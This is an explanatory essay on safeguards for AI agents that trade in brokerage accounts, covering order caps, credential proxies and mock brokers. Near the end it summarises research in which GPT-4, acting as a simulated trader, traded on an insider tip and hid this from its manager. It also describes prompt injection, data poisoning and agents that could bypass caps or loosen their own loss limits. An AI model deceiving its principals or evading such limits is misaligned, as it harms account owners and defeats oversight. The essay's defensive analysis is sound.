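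In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over about seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. As reviewers gained experience, their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

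The paper also reports a larger rise, from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest. That comparison is weaker, because only people who did very many reviews can appear in the latest tenth. Yu and colleagues also had no direct measure of code quality. The agents received updates during the study, and if their code got better, some of the extra approval was deserved. The drop in comments makes it likely, but not certain, that habit explains part of the rise.

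Interviews and damage reports both show that user review can fail. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for instance showing a command that ran a script but not what the script did. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often review works.

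Even a well-rested customer with a single draft to read may also trust a machine's answer over their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than others but were more likely to believe that it was secure. A customer faces a similar problem with Claude's explanation of the USO spread, which was fluent and mostly right. The paper also cites more encouraging usage data, which show that experienced Claude Code users switch on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may be watching for trouble instead of reading every prompt.

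I expect customers to do better with orders than those testers did with commands, and to catch more than 13.6% of the obvious mistakes, such as an extra zero. An order ticket names a stock, a quantity and a price, which most investors can read, and the money is their own. A typical customer also sees a few drafts a week rather than hundreds a day. I do not expect the same improvement for mistakes like the USO one, where the ticket looks fine.

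### Half an hour for one bad order

Suppose an agent drafts 200 orders over a few months and two of them are bad. If the customer spends ten seconds on each draft and catches half of the bad ones, the review takes about 33 minutes in total and one bad order still goes through.

Whether it is worth spending 33 minutes to stop one bad order depends on how much the order would have lost. If it would have lost $50, the customer saved about $90 per hour spent. If it would have emptied the account, the time was clearly well spent. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, though, stopping one bad order would take roughly two hours on average.

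A person can spot the wrong stock or an extra zero in ten seconds. Checking the reasoning behind an options trade might take five minutes, so 200 such drafts would take almost 17 hours. Few people would keep that up, and those who did would lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Keeping approval for the orders that matter

A common reply is that people should approve fewer orders and check each one more carefully. If 20 of the 200 orders are for more than $1,000, the customer can review only those and spend 100 seconds on each in the same 33 minutes. Both bad orders will go through if they are among the other 180, but a cash purchase of stock for $1,000 or less can lose at most $1,000.

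Size should not be the only test. A small order can be unusual because it involves options, a thinly traded company or a stock the customer has never owned. The threshold also has to count related orders together, or an agent could buy $9,000 of a stock in ten orders of $900 without triggering a review. The software that applies the rule should not rely on the agent's explanation of why an order is routine. *Approve What, Exactly?* warns that an agent's claim about where a request came from is not a reliable reason to skip approval.

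The same paper simulated ten-task sessions in which each prompt made the user more likely to approve the next. The best approval policy depended on how quickly the simulated user was assumed to tire. The paper sensibly concludes that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the remaining prompts are the important ones.

Some programmers already work this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who relies on the automated check for all his own coding but goes back to manual review when Claude's work affects other teams. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

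Brokers have been slower to offer the choice. Interactive Brokers' standard connection and Webull's hosted server ask about every order, large or small. Robinhood comes a little closer because certain trades may need approval even when its approvals setting is off, but the customer does not choose which ones. An eligible Interactive Brokers customer can get a similar result by putting a small sum in the partition for routine trades and leaving the rest in the main account, where the agent can only draft orders.

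## The case for narrow credentials and limits the model cannot change

A person who reviews orders can be tired, hurried or asleep. Giving a program very little power limits the harm its mistakes can do, whether or not anyone is watching. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called this least privilege, the rule that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires.

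Their main reason for limiting permissions was that a program with few of them does less damage when it goes wrong. Limiting permissions also leaves fewer programs to investigate when somebody misuses one. They wanted access to be off unless someone had granted it, because when a designer forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate request fails and somebody complains, while a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

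For a trading agent, least privilege means that the owner decides in advance what the agent may do, and ordinary software enforces that decision. A separate account limits which money the agent can access, and least privilege also limits what it can do with that money.

### Why the model should not enforce its own limits

A customer can tell an agent never to spend more than $1,000 on one order, and the model will usually comply. But the instruction is only text that the model processes along with the rest of its input. The model may misinterpret it, fail to apply it in a long session, or follow a later instruction instead. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs.

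Christodorescu and colleagues compare relying on a language model to enforce a rule with relying on the no-execute bit, a hardware setting that stops a computer from running stored data as if it were a program. They ask whether anyone could build a defence on a no-execute bit that worked only some of the time. Engineers can prove that certain conventional programs always enforce a rule, but nobody can prove that about a language model.

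An order cap is a limit on the size or value of an order, enforced by software the agent cannot change. A few lines of code can compare an order's value with $1,000 and refuse anything larger. The code doesn't take the agent's reasons as input, so a persuasive argument cannot get a larger order through. The code may have a bug, but an engineer can test it with orders of $999 and $1,001.

The argument holds even if the owner thinks well of the model. If the agent never tries to exceed the cap, the cap does no harm, and the owner does not have to find out in advance whether the agent would try.

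### Five ways to narrow access

The owner can restrict which account the agent uses, which actions it takes, which instruments it trades, how much it trades and for how long. Buying $200 of one stock requires very little of each. Webull's local server permits far more on its default settings once the customer switches it from the mock broker to live trading:

| | Needed to buy $200 of one stock | Permitted by the local server's defaults |
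|---|---|---|
| Account | One | The server picks a linked account to suit the asset |
| Actions | Fetch a quote, place one buy order | Every tool, including selling and cancelling |
| Instruments | One stock | In the US, any supported stock, option, future, cryptocurrency or event contract |
| Amount | $200 | $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order, with no daily total |
| Time | A few minutes | 15 days, renewed automatically |

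Webull cannot know what a customer will ask for, so some of this gap is unavoidable. The customer can close much of the rest with two settings, one that restricts trading to a list of symbols and another that removes the trading tools.

Webull's hosted server gives customers finer control over which accounts an AI system can reach and what it can read. At login, the customer picks which accounts to connect, and can leave out a margin or retirement account. The customer also approves separate groups of permissions, such as viewing holdings, viewing past orders and fetching market data. Someone who only wants help with research can therefore withhold their portfolio from the AI company.

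The crypto exchange Kraken comes closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's preferred default. Its standard setup for AI apps needs no API key and includes no tools that can trade live or move funds. A customer who wants live trading has to add the trading tools and supply a key, and Kraken advises giving that key the least privilege needed.

Short-lived access tokens can still give an agent long-lasting access. tastytrade's *Agent Quickstart* describes access tokens that last 15 minutes and cannot be extended. But the agent's software can keep getting new ones with its refresh token, so the agent has access for as long as the refresh token lasts. A customer who wants that access to end with the task has to disconnect the agent or revoke the credential.

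### When the task is a sentence

Least privilege is easier to apply to an ordinary phone app than to an AI agent. The app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check the list against the code. An agent's jobs depend on what its owner asks for, so the permissions it needs are harder to list in advance.

Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs to read it but no longer needs to write anything. Least privilege therefore requires working out a new set of permissions from the wording of each request.

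An instruction like "Buy $200 of Apple" nearly defines the permissions the agent needs, but "Cut my exposure to technology before earnings season" leaves open which companies count as technology, how much to sell, and whether the agent may buy something else with the proceeds. If the software interprets the second request narrowly, the agent will keep stopping to ask, while a broad interpretation may leave the agent free to sell half the portfolio.

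A model could draft the permissions, but then a model is again helping to set its own limits. The risk is fairly small if it works only from the owner's sentence. Often that sentence is not enough, because the list of technology holdings is in the account and the earnings dates are on the web. A model that has already read a hostile web page might request permissions that suit the page's author. Clearing the agent's memory before each new request would avoid this, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, but the agent would lose the work it had done. (Some researchers are instead designing agents that keep the owner's instructions separate from the material the agent reads.)

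A more practical approach is to set limits for a type of work. Someone who mainly makes small purchases of funds could limit the agent to ten funds, $300 an order and $600 a week, and handle everything else personally. These limits are looser than any single purchase requires, but the owner sets them once, before the agent has read anything, and the agent cannot change them.

### Keeping the secret away from the agent

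A limit in software works only if every order has to pass through that software. An agent that can run programs and read the account's API key can send an order straight to the broker, bypassing any cap in the local MCP server. This would be easy at tastytrade, whose quickstart guide shows agents how to get a token and place an order without the MCP server. The guide includes instructions to stay on the mock broker until the whole process works and to get a person's approval before using real money, but an agent could fail to follow them.

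A credential proxy is software that holds the secret and makes the authenticated call, so that the agent never sees the secret. It works as follows:

1. The owner stores the broker's key in the proxy and records the broker's address.
2. The agent receives only a name for the connection, such as "broker".
3. To place an order, the agent asks the proxy to send a request over that connection.
4. The proxy checks that the request is going to the recorded address. It can also check the order against the owner's limits.
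5. The proxy adds the key and sends the request.
6. The proxy passes the broker's answer back to the agent, without the key.

Instructions on a hostile web page cannot make the agent reveal the key, because the agent does not have it. If they lead the agent to send a request to the attacker's server, the proxy will not attach the key.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a proxy of this kind on 27 September. All five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the product. They ran a fixed set of 16 probes from inside the code sandbox where an agent's programs would run, and all gave the result they wanted.

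One probe sent a request to GitHub, the code-hosting site, without a credential. GitHub accepted it, which showed that the proxy had added the credential. Other probes searched the sandbox's settings and 12 places where programs often keep secrets, and found none. The team also sent requests to three services that return a copy of whatever they receive, and none of the copies contained a credential. A request to OpenAI failed for lack of a credential, so the proxy was not sending its GitHub credential to other sites.

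A second connection, to a source of economic data, failed because the provider expected the key in the web address and the proxy was set up to send it in a header, a separate part of the request. Nothing leaked, and the score of 16 out of 16 does not count this failure because the team scored security separately from whether a connection worked.

The results are believable, but they cover a small part of the problem. Sixteen checks by the vendor's own staff cannot show how well the product would resist a determined attacker. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, where a permitted site passes a request on to another address. They suggest running an established set of prompt-injection attacks as the most useful next step.

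They acknowledge that a proxy leaves some problems unsolved. They scored eight threats before and after introducing it, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of one to five. By their own judgement, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. An agent that cannot see a trading key can still ask the proxy to sell everything, and the proxy will add the key and send the order unless some other rule forbids it.

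The brokers' local servers already do part of a proxy's job. Webull's server uses the key only inside its own process and keeps it out of the results the model sees. Because an agent may be able to read a settings file in the project folder, Webull recommends putting the key in the AI app's configuration instead. But that is also a file on the same computer, and an agent with full access to the disk might find the key there or raise the cap, which is also a setting. Limits on the broker's own computers are stronger because they apply however the order arrives.

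### Cards and signed payments

Payment cards offer a simpler version of the same idea. With Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*, the agent gets a virtual card number and can see only that card's spending history and settings. The customer must either approve each purchase in the Robinhood Banking app or set a monthly limit.

A card with a $300 monthly limit caps the agent's total spending whether it makes one purchase or 50, which a limit on each purchase would not do. The agent sees the card number and could leak it, so the card is not a credential proxy. But leaking a number with $300 left on it is a much smaller problem than leaking the number of the customer's main card.

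Signed payment instructions go further by fixing the details of one payment. A digital signature lets the recipient check who approved a message and whether anyone has altered it since. Suppose the owner's phone signs an instruction to pay a shop $40 by Friday, using a key the agent does not have. The agent can deliver the instruction, but if it changes the amount or the shop, the signature no longer matches.

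Crypto wallets rely on signatures in a similar way. Base's *Approval Mode* describes an MCP server that returns a link whenever an agent tries to send or swap crypto. The owner opens the link and approves the transaction in a Base Account, while the agent waits for the result. MetaMask, another wallet, pauses a transaction that breaks its policy until the owner responds by phone or email.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended locks that need two keys, held by different people or programs, so that a single accident or deception cannot open them. In these examples, the owner holds one of the keys. tastytrade also requires two steps to place an order, but its agent can complete both alone.

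### What tastytrade's token proves

tastytrade's *MCP Server* describes 84 tools, of which 70 only read. Five of the others submit or change orders, and each of these requires a confirmation token. To get one, the agent first asks for a dry run, in which the broker's system checks one exact order and reports its cost and any warnings without sending it.

Suppose the agent requests a dry run of an order for ten shares at a limit of $80. The server returns the result with a token that works once and expires after 60 seconds. It ties the token to a hash, a short code computed from the order's details and destination. When the agent submits the order, the server computes the hash again. If the agent has changed ten shares to 1,000, the codes differ and the server rejects the order.

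The token proves that the order submitted is the order checked. This catches an agent that garbles a number between the two steps, and it forces the agent to get the costs and warnings before it can trade. It does not prove that anyone approved the order, because the same agent requests the token and redeems it. Inskip reports that tastytrade acknowledges this in its documentation. An agent that has decided to buy 1,000 shares of the wrong company can do a dry run of that order and then submit it.

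When tastytrade announced the server, it wrote that the account owner must confirm every trade. But its disclosures make customers responsible for any "automated or unattended trading" through the server, so the server evidently does not require a person to confirm each trade. The announcement may refer to the prompts in the customer's AI app, where the customer can approve a tool once or for all later uses. The word "confirmation" in a tool's description therefore does not guarantee that the customer will see the order first.

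The token also does not prevent a duplicate order when the broker's reply is lost. The agent cannot reuse the token, but it can request another dry run and buy the same shares again, and tastytrade does not remove duplicates. tastytrade advises giving each order its own label and searching existing orders for that label before retrying.

Seven tools that cancel or delete things have neither a token nor a dry run. Five of them change watchlists or delete price alerts, and move no money. The other two cancel orders, which can cost a customer money. Suppose a customer owns 100 shares at $50 and has a standing order to sell if the price falls to $45. The agent cancels that order, and the stock falls to $30. The customer has lost about $1,500 more than if the order had sold the shares near $45.

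A read-only setting removes all 14 tools that change anything, including the cancellation tools. If the customer mistypes the setting, the server still restricts access. Similarly, if the customer misspells the choice of environment, the server connects to the mock broker. But if the customer makes no choice, it connects to the live account, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice about defaults less well.

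The server also refuses any order that would use more than $50,000 of buying power, which is the account's capacity to open positions. The customer can lower this limit and probably should. The default has no effect on a $5,000 cash account, which could not fund an order that large.

Buying power can also understate the risk. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now, and the customer puts down only a deposit. A contract that covers $100,000 of an index and requires an $8,000 deposit uses $8,000 of buying power, but a 10% fall in the index would cost the buyer $10,000.

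There is also a limit of 50 calls a second, which allows more than a million over a US trading day of six and a half hours. The limit protects tastytrade's computers from overload, but it will not stop an agent from trading too much.

tastytrade ranks the confirmation token first among its protections and the order checks second. That order makes sense for an agent that means well and makes slips. For an agent that has been misled, a low cap is worth more, since the agent can get as many tokens as it wants.

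### Webull's lower caps and symbol list

Webull's local server, by contrast, recommends previewing an order but does not require it. Its default caps are much lower, at $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order. The share cap is the tighter limit for stocks under $10, so an agent can buy at most $2,000 of a $2 stock in one order. This is useful because cheap stocks are often the easiest to manipulate.

The symbol list may be the most valuable of Webull's settings, although it is empty by default and an empty list means no restriction. A customer who lists five large funds rules out every obscure company, so the server does not have to judge whether the agent has a good reason to buy one. Webull recommends using the list in its Hong Kong documentation, which also lists separate default caps of HK$80,000 for Hong Kong shares and 70,000 yuan for mainland Chinese shares.

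Most brokers offer less. Inskip found no order caps that customers could set at Robinhood or Public, and none published by TradeStation or documented for Interactive Brokers' standard connection. Of the seven brokers, she reports caps only at Webull and tastytrade. Webull's caps are on its local server, where an agent can trade on its own, while its hosted server relies mainly on the customer's confirmation.

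### Twenty orders under the cap

Consider an agent with a $5,000 account and an order cap of $1,000. The cap stops it from putting everything into one stock with a single mistaken order. It does not stop the agent from placing 20 orders of $1,000 in a day, buying and selling as it changes its mind. (In a cash account, rules on unsettled sales may slow it down.)

Suppose each order costs 0.2% of its value in slippage and the gap between buying and selling prices. A $1,000 order then costs $2, and 20 of them in a day cost $40, or 0.8% of a $5,000 account, even though no order exceeds the per-order cap.

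The missing control is a limit on turnover, the total value of orders in a period. If the agent may trade only $2,000 a day, the same costs come to at most $4. Lowering the order cap to $500 would not have the same effect, because the agent could place 40 orders.

A loss limit stops the agent after the account has fallen by a set amount over a set period. A limit of 3% a day would never stop this agent, because it loses only 0.8% a day and the count resets each morning. A limit of 3% a week would stop it on the fourth day, when its losses reached $160. Loss limits and turnover limits complement each other, since one bad investment can fall steadily while turnover stays low.

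NinjaTrader's *Safety & Disclosures* describes both narrow credentials and limits the model cannot change. The futures platform's MCP server was still in beta and limited to simulated money in July 2026. When customers approve a connection, they can cap the agent's total exposure and its trading volume per session, and these caps apply only to the agent. The account can also have daily and weekly loss limits, which apply to everyone who trades in it.

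A serious weakness of the design is that an agent with the right permissions can use one of its own tools to change the account's risk settings. NinjaTrader marks the tool as destructive so that the AI app can ask the customer before using it, but the customer's settings determine whether the app asks. A loss limit does not reliably constrain an agent that can loosen it. The tool might reasonably let an agent tighten a limit, but any loosening should require the customer to log in.

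### Trades that benefit someone else

Even when an account's credential bars withdrawals, an outsider can profit by selling the account overpriced shares.

Suppose a rarely traded share is worth about $1, and someone with a large holding offers shares at $1.50. An agent buys 600 for $900, which is below a $1,000 order cap. The customer now has shares worth about $600 and has lost about $300 to the seller, who needed no access to the customer's account. The loss is the same whether the agent bought because of a planted message or its own poor reasoning. A thief with a stolen trading key could also cause it.

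This is much harder to do with a heavily traded stock. If thousands of people are selling a share at $80, nobody can sell it for $120. Restricting trades to a list of large stocks and funds therefore protects against this danger better than a ban on withdrawals does. The list should cover options as well, since some options on well-known companies rarely trade and have wide gaps between buying and selling prices.

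A loss limit may react too late. If the account values the shares at their last traded price of $1.50, the customer appears to have lost nothing. By the time the price falls back to $1, the agent may have made four more purchases. Five orders of $900 would have turned $4,500 into shares worth $3,000, a loss of 30% of the account. A turnover limit of $2,000 a day would have allowed only two of those orders.

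### What tight limits cost

Every limit that blocks bad orders also blocks some good ones. A customer with a list of five funds cannot ask the agent to buy a sixth without changing the list. An agent that may trade for one hour a day cannot respond to news at any other time. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a general trade-off between giving an agent more access, which lets it do its tasks better, and following least privilege, which means giving it less.

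Limits can increase a loss. If an agent holds $4,000 of a falling stock and may trade only $2,000 a day, selling takes two days. If the price drops 10% overnight, the second half brings in $200 less. NinjaTrader partly avoids this by checking its connection caps only on orders that open a position, so the caps don't stop an agent from closing one. But if sales are unrestricted, someone could trick an agent into selling good shares too cheaply. A sensible compromise would exempt only sales of heavily traded stocks from the turnover limit.

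Setting the limits also takes some skill. Saltzer and Schroeder thought a protection mechanism should match how its users think, because people make errors when they have to translate their needs into an unfamiliar language. A customer who wants to "keep it small and stick to funds" must turn that into a value for `WEBULL_MAX_ORDER_NOTIONAL_USD` and a list of ticker symbols. Many people who want a trading agent they can instruct in plain English would rather not edit a settings file.

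People who find a limit annoying tend to raise it and leave it there. A customer who needs to move $20,000 once might raise the cap to $20,000 and then keep it there for purchases that are usually $200, 100 times smaller. It would be better for the customer to place the rare large order by hand, or for the broker to offer a higher cap that expires the same day.

Even well-chosen limits don't test whether a trade is wise. The USO options spread that Claude drafted for Inskip cost about $280 per contract, so a $1,000 cap would have allowed it, and a dry run would probably not have revealed a problem. The limits would only have stopped the agent from buying too many contracts, such as 50.

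For many customers, a limit on order size would create little extra work, and they can estimate how much from their own trading history. If only three of last year's 60 orders were for more than $1,000, a cap at that level would mean placing about three orders a year by hand.

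## The case for starting on a mock broker

Caps and narrow permissions limit what a bad order can cost, but the owner still doesn't know how often the agent will try to place one. NinjaTrader tells customers to use simulated money first to learn how an agent behaves, and Inskip advises against letting any agent place live orders in its first session.

Practice on a mock broker can reveal mistakes that the owner never thought to write a limit for. Someone who has never heard of a partial fill won't set a rule about one, but may notice when the agent reports owning ten shares and the account shows six. The owner can also run tests that few people would try with their savings, such as repeating the same test 50 times or cutting the connection in the middle of an order to see what the agent does next.

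A real account holding $100 is a poor place to learn whether an agent confuses 20 shares with 2,000, and repeated tests there cost money. However, *Paper Trading*, the broker Alpaca's guide to its practice service, acknowledges that even small real trades can reveal problems that a simulation misses. NinjaTrader recommends doing both, starting with simulated money and making small trades after moving to a live account.

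### From order to simulated fill

Alpaca's paper account accepts the same messages as its live account but does not send orders to an exchange. It uses real-time quotes to simulate when an order would fill. A buy limit order fills once its limit is at or above the ask, the lowest price at which anyone is offering the stock.

Suppose an agent orders two shares at a limit of $80 while the ask is $80.02. The order waits. If the ask falls to $79.99, the service records a purchase, takes $159.98 from the simulated cash and adds two shares to the simulated holdings. The agent sees those shares when it next checks its holdings. A sell limit order likewise waits until the bid, the highest price anyone is offering to pay, reaches its limit.

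Alpaca says its mock trading works the same way as live trading except for how orders are routed, so it should also check that the account has enough buying power. The mock account starts with $100,000 unless the customer chooses another amount. One time in ten, only a random part of an order that is ready to fill is filled at first.

tastytrade's sandbox seems to decide fills differently. tastytrade's walkthrough for agents orders one Apple share at a limit of $1, which no real seller would accept, and ends by having the agent confirm the fill. An older introduction from tastytrade mentions custom logic that makes it easy to simulate a complete fill, a partial fill or an order that stays open. A fill in this sandbox therefore shows that the agent can complete the procedure, but probably says nothing about whether it chose a sensible price.

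tastytrade's *Sandbox Environment* adds that quotes are always 15 minutes late and that the system deletes all trades and positions every 24 hours. Nobody can use it to rehearse a strategy that holds a stock for a week. tastyware's *Paper API* also complains that the sandbox supports only a few symbols and gives testers no control over fills. The second complaint conflicts with tastytrade's introduction, and tastyware sells a competing mock service.

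A mock broker has to imitate the exchange as well as the broker. Interactive Brokers' *I Received an Execution in my Paper Trader Account* gives this as the reason simulated prices cannot exactly match real ones. That mismatch limits what a profit in a paper account can prove.

### Backtests, dry runs and shadow mode

Three other kinds of test also avoid risking money, and people sometimes confuse them with mock trading:

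| | Prices | What happens to an order | What the agent sees afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Recorded in the past | A program estimates whether it would have filled | Simulated holdings |
| Dry run | Current | The broker checks it and reports the cost and any warnings | No change |
| Shadow mode | Current | The software records it and does not send it | The real account, unchanged |
| Mock broker | Current or delayed | The service simulates a fill | Simulated holdings that include the trade |

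A backtest can run through ten years of prices in minutes, which makes it useful for testing a fixed rule such as selling any stock that falls 15%. It is less useful for testing a language model, which may have learned during training how those years turned out. Recorded prices also cannot react to the test's orders. The backtesting tool HftBacktest therefore assumes that orders are too small to move the price, and its documentation page *Order Fill* tells users to check the results in a live market. Alpaca recommends mock trading to catch problems that a backtest may miss, such as a dropped connection.

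A dry run covers only one order, so an agent could pass it with a perfectly good order and then place that order twice.

Shadow mode comes closest to the owner's real situation. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood* describes software that runs in shadow mode by default. It reads the customer's real holdings and buying power, fetches quotes for the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index and anything else the customer owns, and asks a model for orders. It then applies its own limits, has Robinhood review each remaining order, and records the order as skipped. The software sends orders to the market only if both the customer has enabled live trading for that agent and the server's operator has turned on execution.

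In shadow mode the account never changes, so an agent that "buys" Apple on Monday sees no Apple shares on Tuesday and may propose the same purchase again. The owner cannot tell from the log whether the agent would have stopped after the first purchase. On a mock broker, the shares would be in the account on Tuesday, so a second purchase would be a real sign of trouble.

Shadow mode also needs a live credential, so a changed setting can let the system place real trades. FinAgent Orchestration's default cap of $25 per order would at least keep each early mistake small. Shadow mode also reveals the customer's real portfolio to the AI company, whereas a mock account can hold invented positions.

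### Keeping mock and live apart

A mock service has to resemble the live one closely, or tests on it won't show how the AI system would behave on the live one. But the resemblance also makes the two easy to mix up. Alpaca customers switch between them by replacing the API key and the web address. Webull developers only need to change the address, according to the company's *SDKs and Tools*.

Separate credentials are the best protection against mixing up mock and live trading. At tastytrade, a refresh token from the sandbox cannot produce an access token for live trading, or vice versa. If a customer with sandbox credentials points the server at the live address by mistake, every call fails, so no order goes out. NinjaTrader likewise prevents a demo connection from reaching a live account.

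tastytrade warns that this failure is uninformative, because every call returns the error `auth_failed` without a reason. A frustrated customer might try the other set of credentials to see if they work. So might an agent that can read both sets and is trying to finish its task. The simplest precaution is to keep live credentials off the computer until the rehearsal is over.

tastytrade's sandbox makes that harder. It returns an error when the agent makes an ordinary request for a quote, and the agent walkthrough suggests fetching the quote from the live service with separate credentials. Doing so puts a live credential back within the agent's reach. The walkthrough also offers a streaming feed, which may be delayed in the sandbox, but the delay matters little for a first rehearsal.

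Environment labels help when the other barriers fail. The tastytrade server includes one in its startup message, in the instructions it gives the agent, and on every order and dry-run result. The label on each order is more useful than the startup message, because it shows in a saved transcript where the order went, while the startup message goes into a log that many customers will never open. A short program could check the order label and stop the test if it ever shows the live service.

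### When the customer sets nothing

The default environment matters most to someone who pastes in a configuration and starts typing. tastytrade defaults to the live environment, arguing that people would get into the habit of overriding a default that lacked price quotes. Yet in the same documentation, it recommends testing with paper trading before connecting a live account.

tastytrade is probably right about the habit. A new user would ask for the price of Apple, get an error, look up the fix and switch to the live service within minutes. But that user would at least have chosen the live service. A careless user who relies on the current default may never learn that there was a choice. The server could instead refuse to start until the customer names an environment, which would add one line to the setup and avoid both problems.

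Webull's sandbox default has a different risk, which is that a careless user may believe a practice order was real. Suppose a customer asks the agent to sell 100 shares at $50, and the order goes to the sandbox. If the stock falls to $45 before the customer notices, the mistake has cost $500. This is less dangerous than an accidental live order, since the loss comes from a position the customer had already chosen to hold. The customer can also discover the error by looking at the real account.

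Many people copy the sample configuration, and the samples do not follow the defaults. All three samples in Webull's Singapore documentation set the environment to production, as does one that Webull publishes with the software. A customer who copies one of these and adds live keys will trade with real money, despite the safer default. tastytrade's sample for Claude Desktop is set to use the sandbox, but its sample command for Claude Code sets no environment and so connects to the live service.

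tastytrade's instructions for agents add to the confusion. tastytrade tells them that the sandbox is the default for development, so an agent that had read this could assume that a server with no environment set was safe. It would have to notice the server's own announcement to learn otherwise.

Other firms require more deliberate steps before an agent can trade live. Alpaca's server uses the paper account unless the customer supplies live keys and changes a setting. Moomoo's downloadable agent skills start in simulation and prompt for the customer's trading password before a live order. Kraken's standard tools cannot trade live, but they let an agent practise at live prices. Public has no paper trading, so its customers would have to practise elsewhere. They could use Alpaca, which gives a paper account to anyone in the world with an email address, but an agent would not learn Public's order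 format there.

A customer who has created only mock credentials cannot place a live order by accident, whichever environment is the default, so the credentials are a better safeguard than the environment setting.

### Mistakes a rehearsal can find

Format errors are the easiest to find because the service rejects the order. tastytrade requires a hyphen in field names such as `order-type` and a slash before a futures contract's symbol. An agent that gets either wrong receives an error and can try again.

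A mistaken order is more dangerous when the service accepts it. An agent asked to buy $200 of a stock might enter 200 as the number of shares. At $80 a share, that is a $16,000 order. Alpaca's default paper account has $100,000, so the order would fill, and an owner who only checked for error messages would miss the mistake. A live cash account with $5,000 would have rejected the order. The owner should give the mock account the same balance as the planned live one and check the order quantities as well as the error messages.

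Duplicate orders take more effort to trigger. A tester can let an order through but block the reply, then see whether the agent checks for the order before resending it, as tastytrade's *Idempotency & retries* advises.

The guide also claims that the confirmation token prevents duplicate orders from agents that use the MCP server, but an agent can bypass this protection by doing a new dry run. A rehearsal on a mock broker shows whether the agent does this. One trial is not enough because the same model may search for the order on one run and resend it on the next.

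An agent can also be wrong about what an account holds. After a successful submission, tastytrade returns the status "Routed", which means the order has gone out but has not been filled. An agent that reads this as a purchase may tell its owner about shares the account does not hold, or try to sell them. Even "Filled" can appear before tastytrade has finished processing every part of an options spread, so it advises checking again after a short delay if a part looks incomplete.

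Partial fills cause the same confusion. At Alpaca's rate of one in ten, a test with ten fillable orders has about a 65% chance of including at least one partial fill, and a test with 30 has about a 96% chance. Some services let the tester force a particular result instead of waiting for it. DriveWealth's *Testing in sandbox* lists combinations of symbol and quantity that do this. An order for 176 shares of HL, for instance, fills only half, so the tester can ask the agent how many shares it owns and check that it answers 88.

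Even tastytrade's daily sandbox reset can test whether an agent checks its account before acting. An agent that relies on yesterday's notes will act as if it still holds stocks that the reset deleted. Webull's test credentials are less suitable for this because they are public, so an agent may find positions that another tester opened.

### GPT-4 and the insider tip

Besides accidental mistakes like these, a simulation can show an agent deliberately doing something it has been told is forbidden. The best-known example is in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023), a paper from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

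The researchers had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, act as an autonomous trader at an invented firm. The messages, market and trades were simulated. The researchers put the model under pressure in three ways: a manager wrote that the firm needed much better results next quarter, the model's search for low- and medium-risk trades failed, and a colleague predicted a market downturn. Another colleague then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger and said management would not approve of trading on it.

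GPT-4 traded on the tip in about 75% of runs, and in about 90% of those it hid the real reason from its manager when it reported the trade. So about two-thirds of all runs ended with an insider trade and a misleading report. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it kept up the deception about 90% of the time. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and it made the trade less often when the researchers reduced the pressure.

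In a later Apollo study, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reused the scenario with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which also concealed insider trades. Their main aim was to detect the deception from the model's internal activity. Set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, their detector caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. Customers who connect Claude or ChatGPT to their accounts cannot use such a detector themselves, because they have no access to the model's internals. Neither study measured how often the models that people now connect to brokers conceal such trades.

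The researchers found the misconduct because they could compare the tip, the trade and the report. A broker's paper account alone would have shown only a valid purchase that the firm could afford, and perhaps a profit when the merger became public. A test that scored the agent on returns would have counted the run as a success.

An owner can do a simple version of this. A retail agent might come across inside information if it reads its owner's work email. To test for this, the owner could put an invented tip in a test mailbox, connect the agent to a mock broker and ask it afterwards to explain its trades. If the agent trades on the tip or lies about it, the owner has a good reason not to connect it to real money. If it does neither, that is weaker evidence in favour of connecting it, partly because some models can recognise a test.

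## Can false or hostile information make an agent trade against its owner?

During a rehearsal, the owner chooses what the agent reads. Once the agent trades with real money, strangers write much of what it reads, and if it trades alone, nobody checks its orders.

A stranger can mislead the agent in two ways. Suppose the owner holds 300 shares of a company and asks the agent to read the news every morning and sell if the company is in serious trouble. In a prompt injection, somebody's post tells the agent to spend the account's cash on another stock, and the agent obeys. In data poisoning, the post falsely reports that a regulator is investigating the company. The agent then sells, just as the owner told it to. (Data poisoning can also mean corrupting the material that developers train a model on. Here it means false facts that reach a finished model while it works.)

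A system that checks orders against the owner's request could refuse an injected instruction, since the owner never asked for that action, but the check would not catch an order based on a false report, because that order fits the request.

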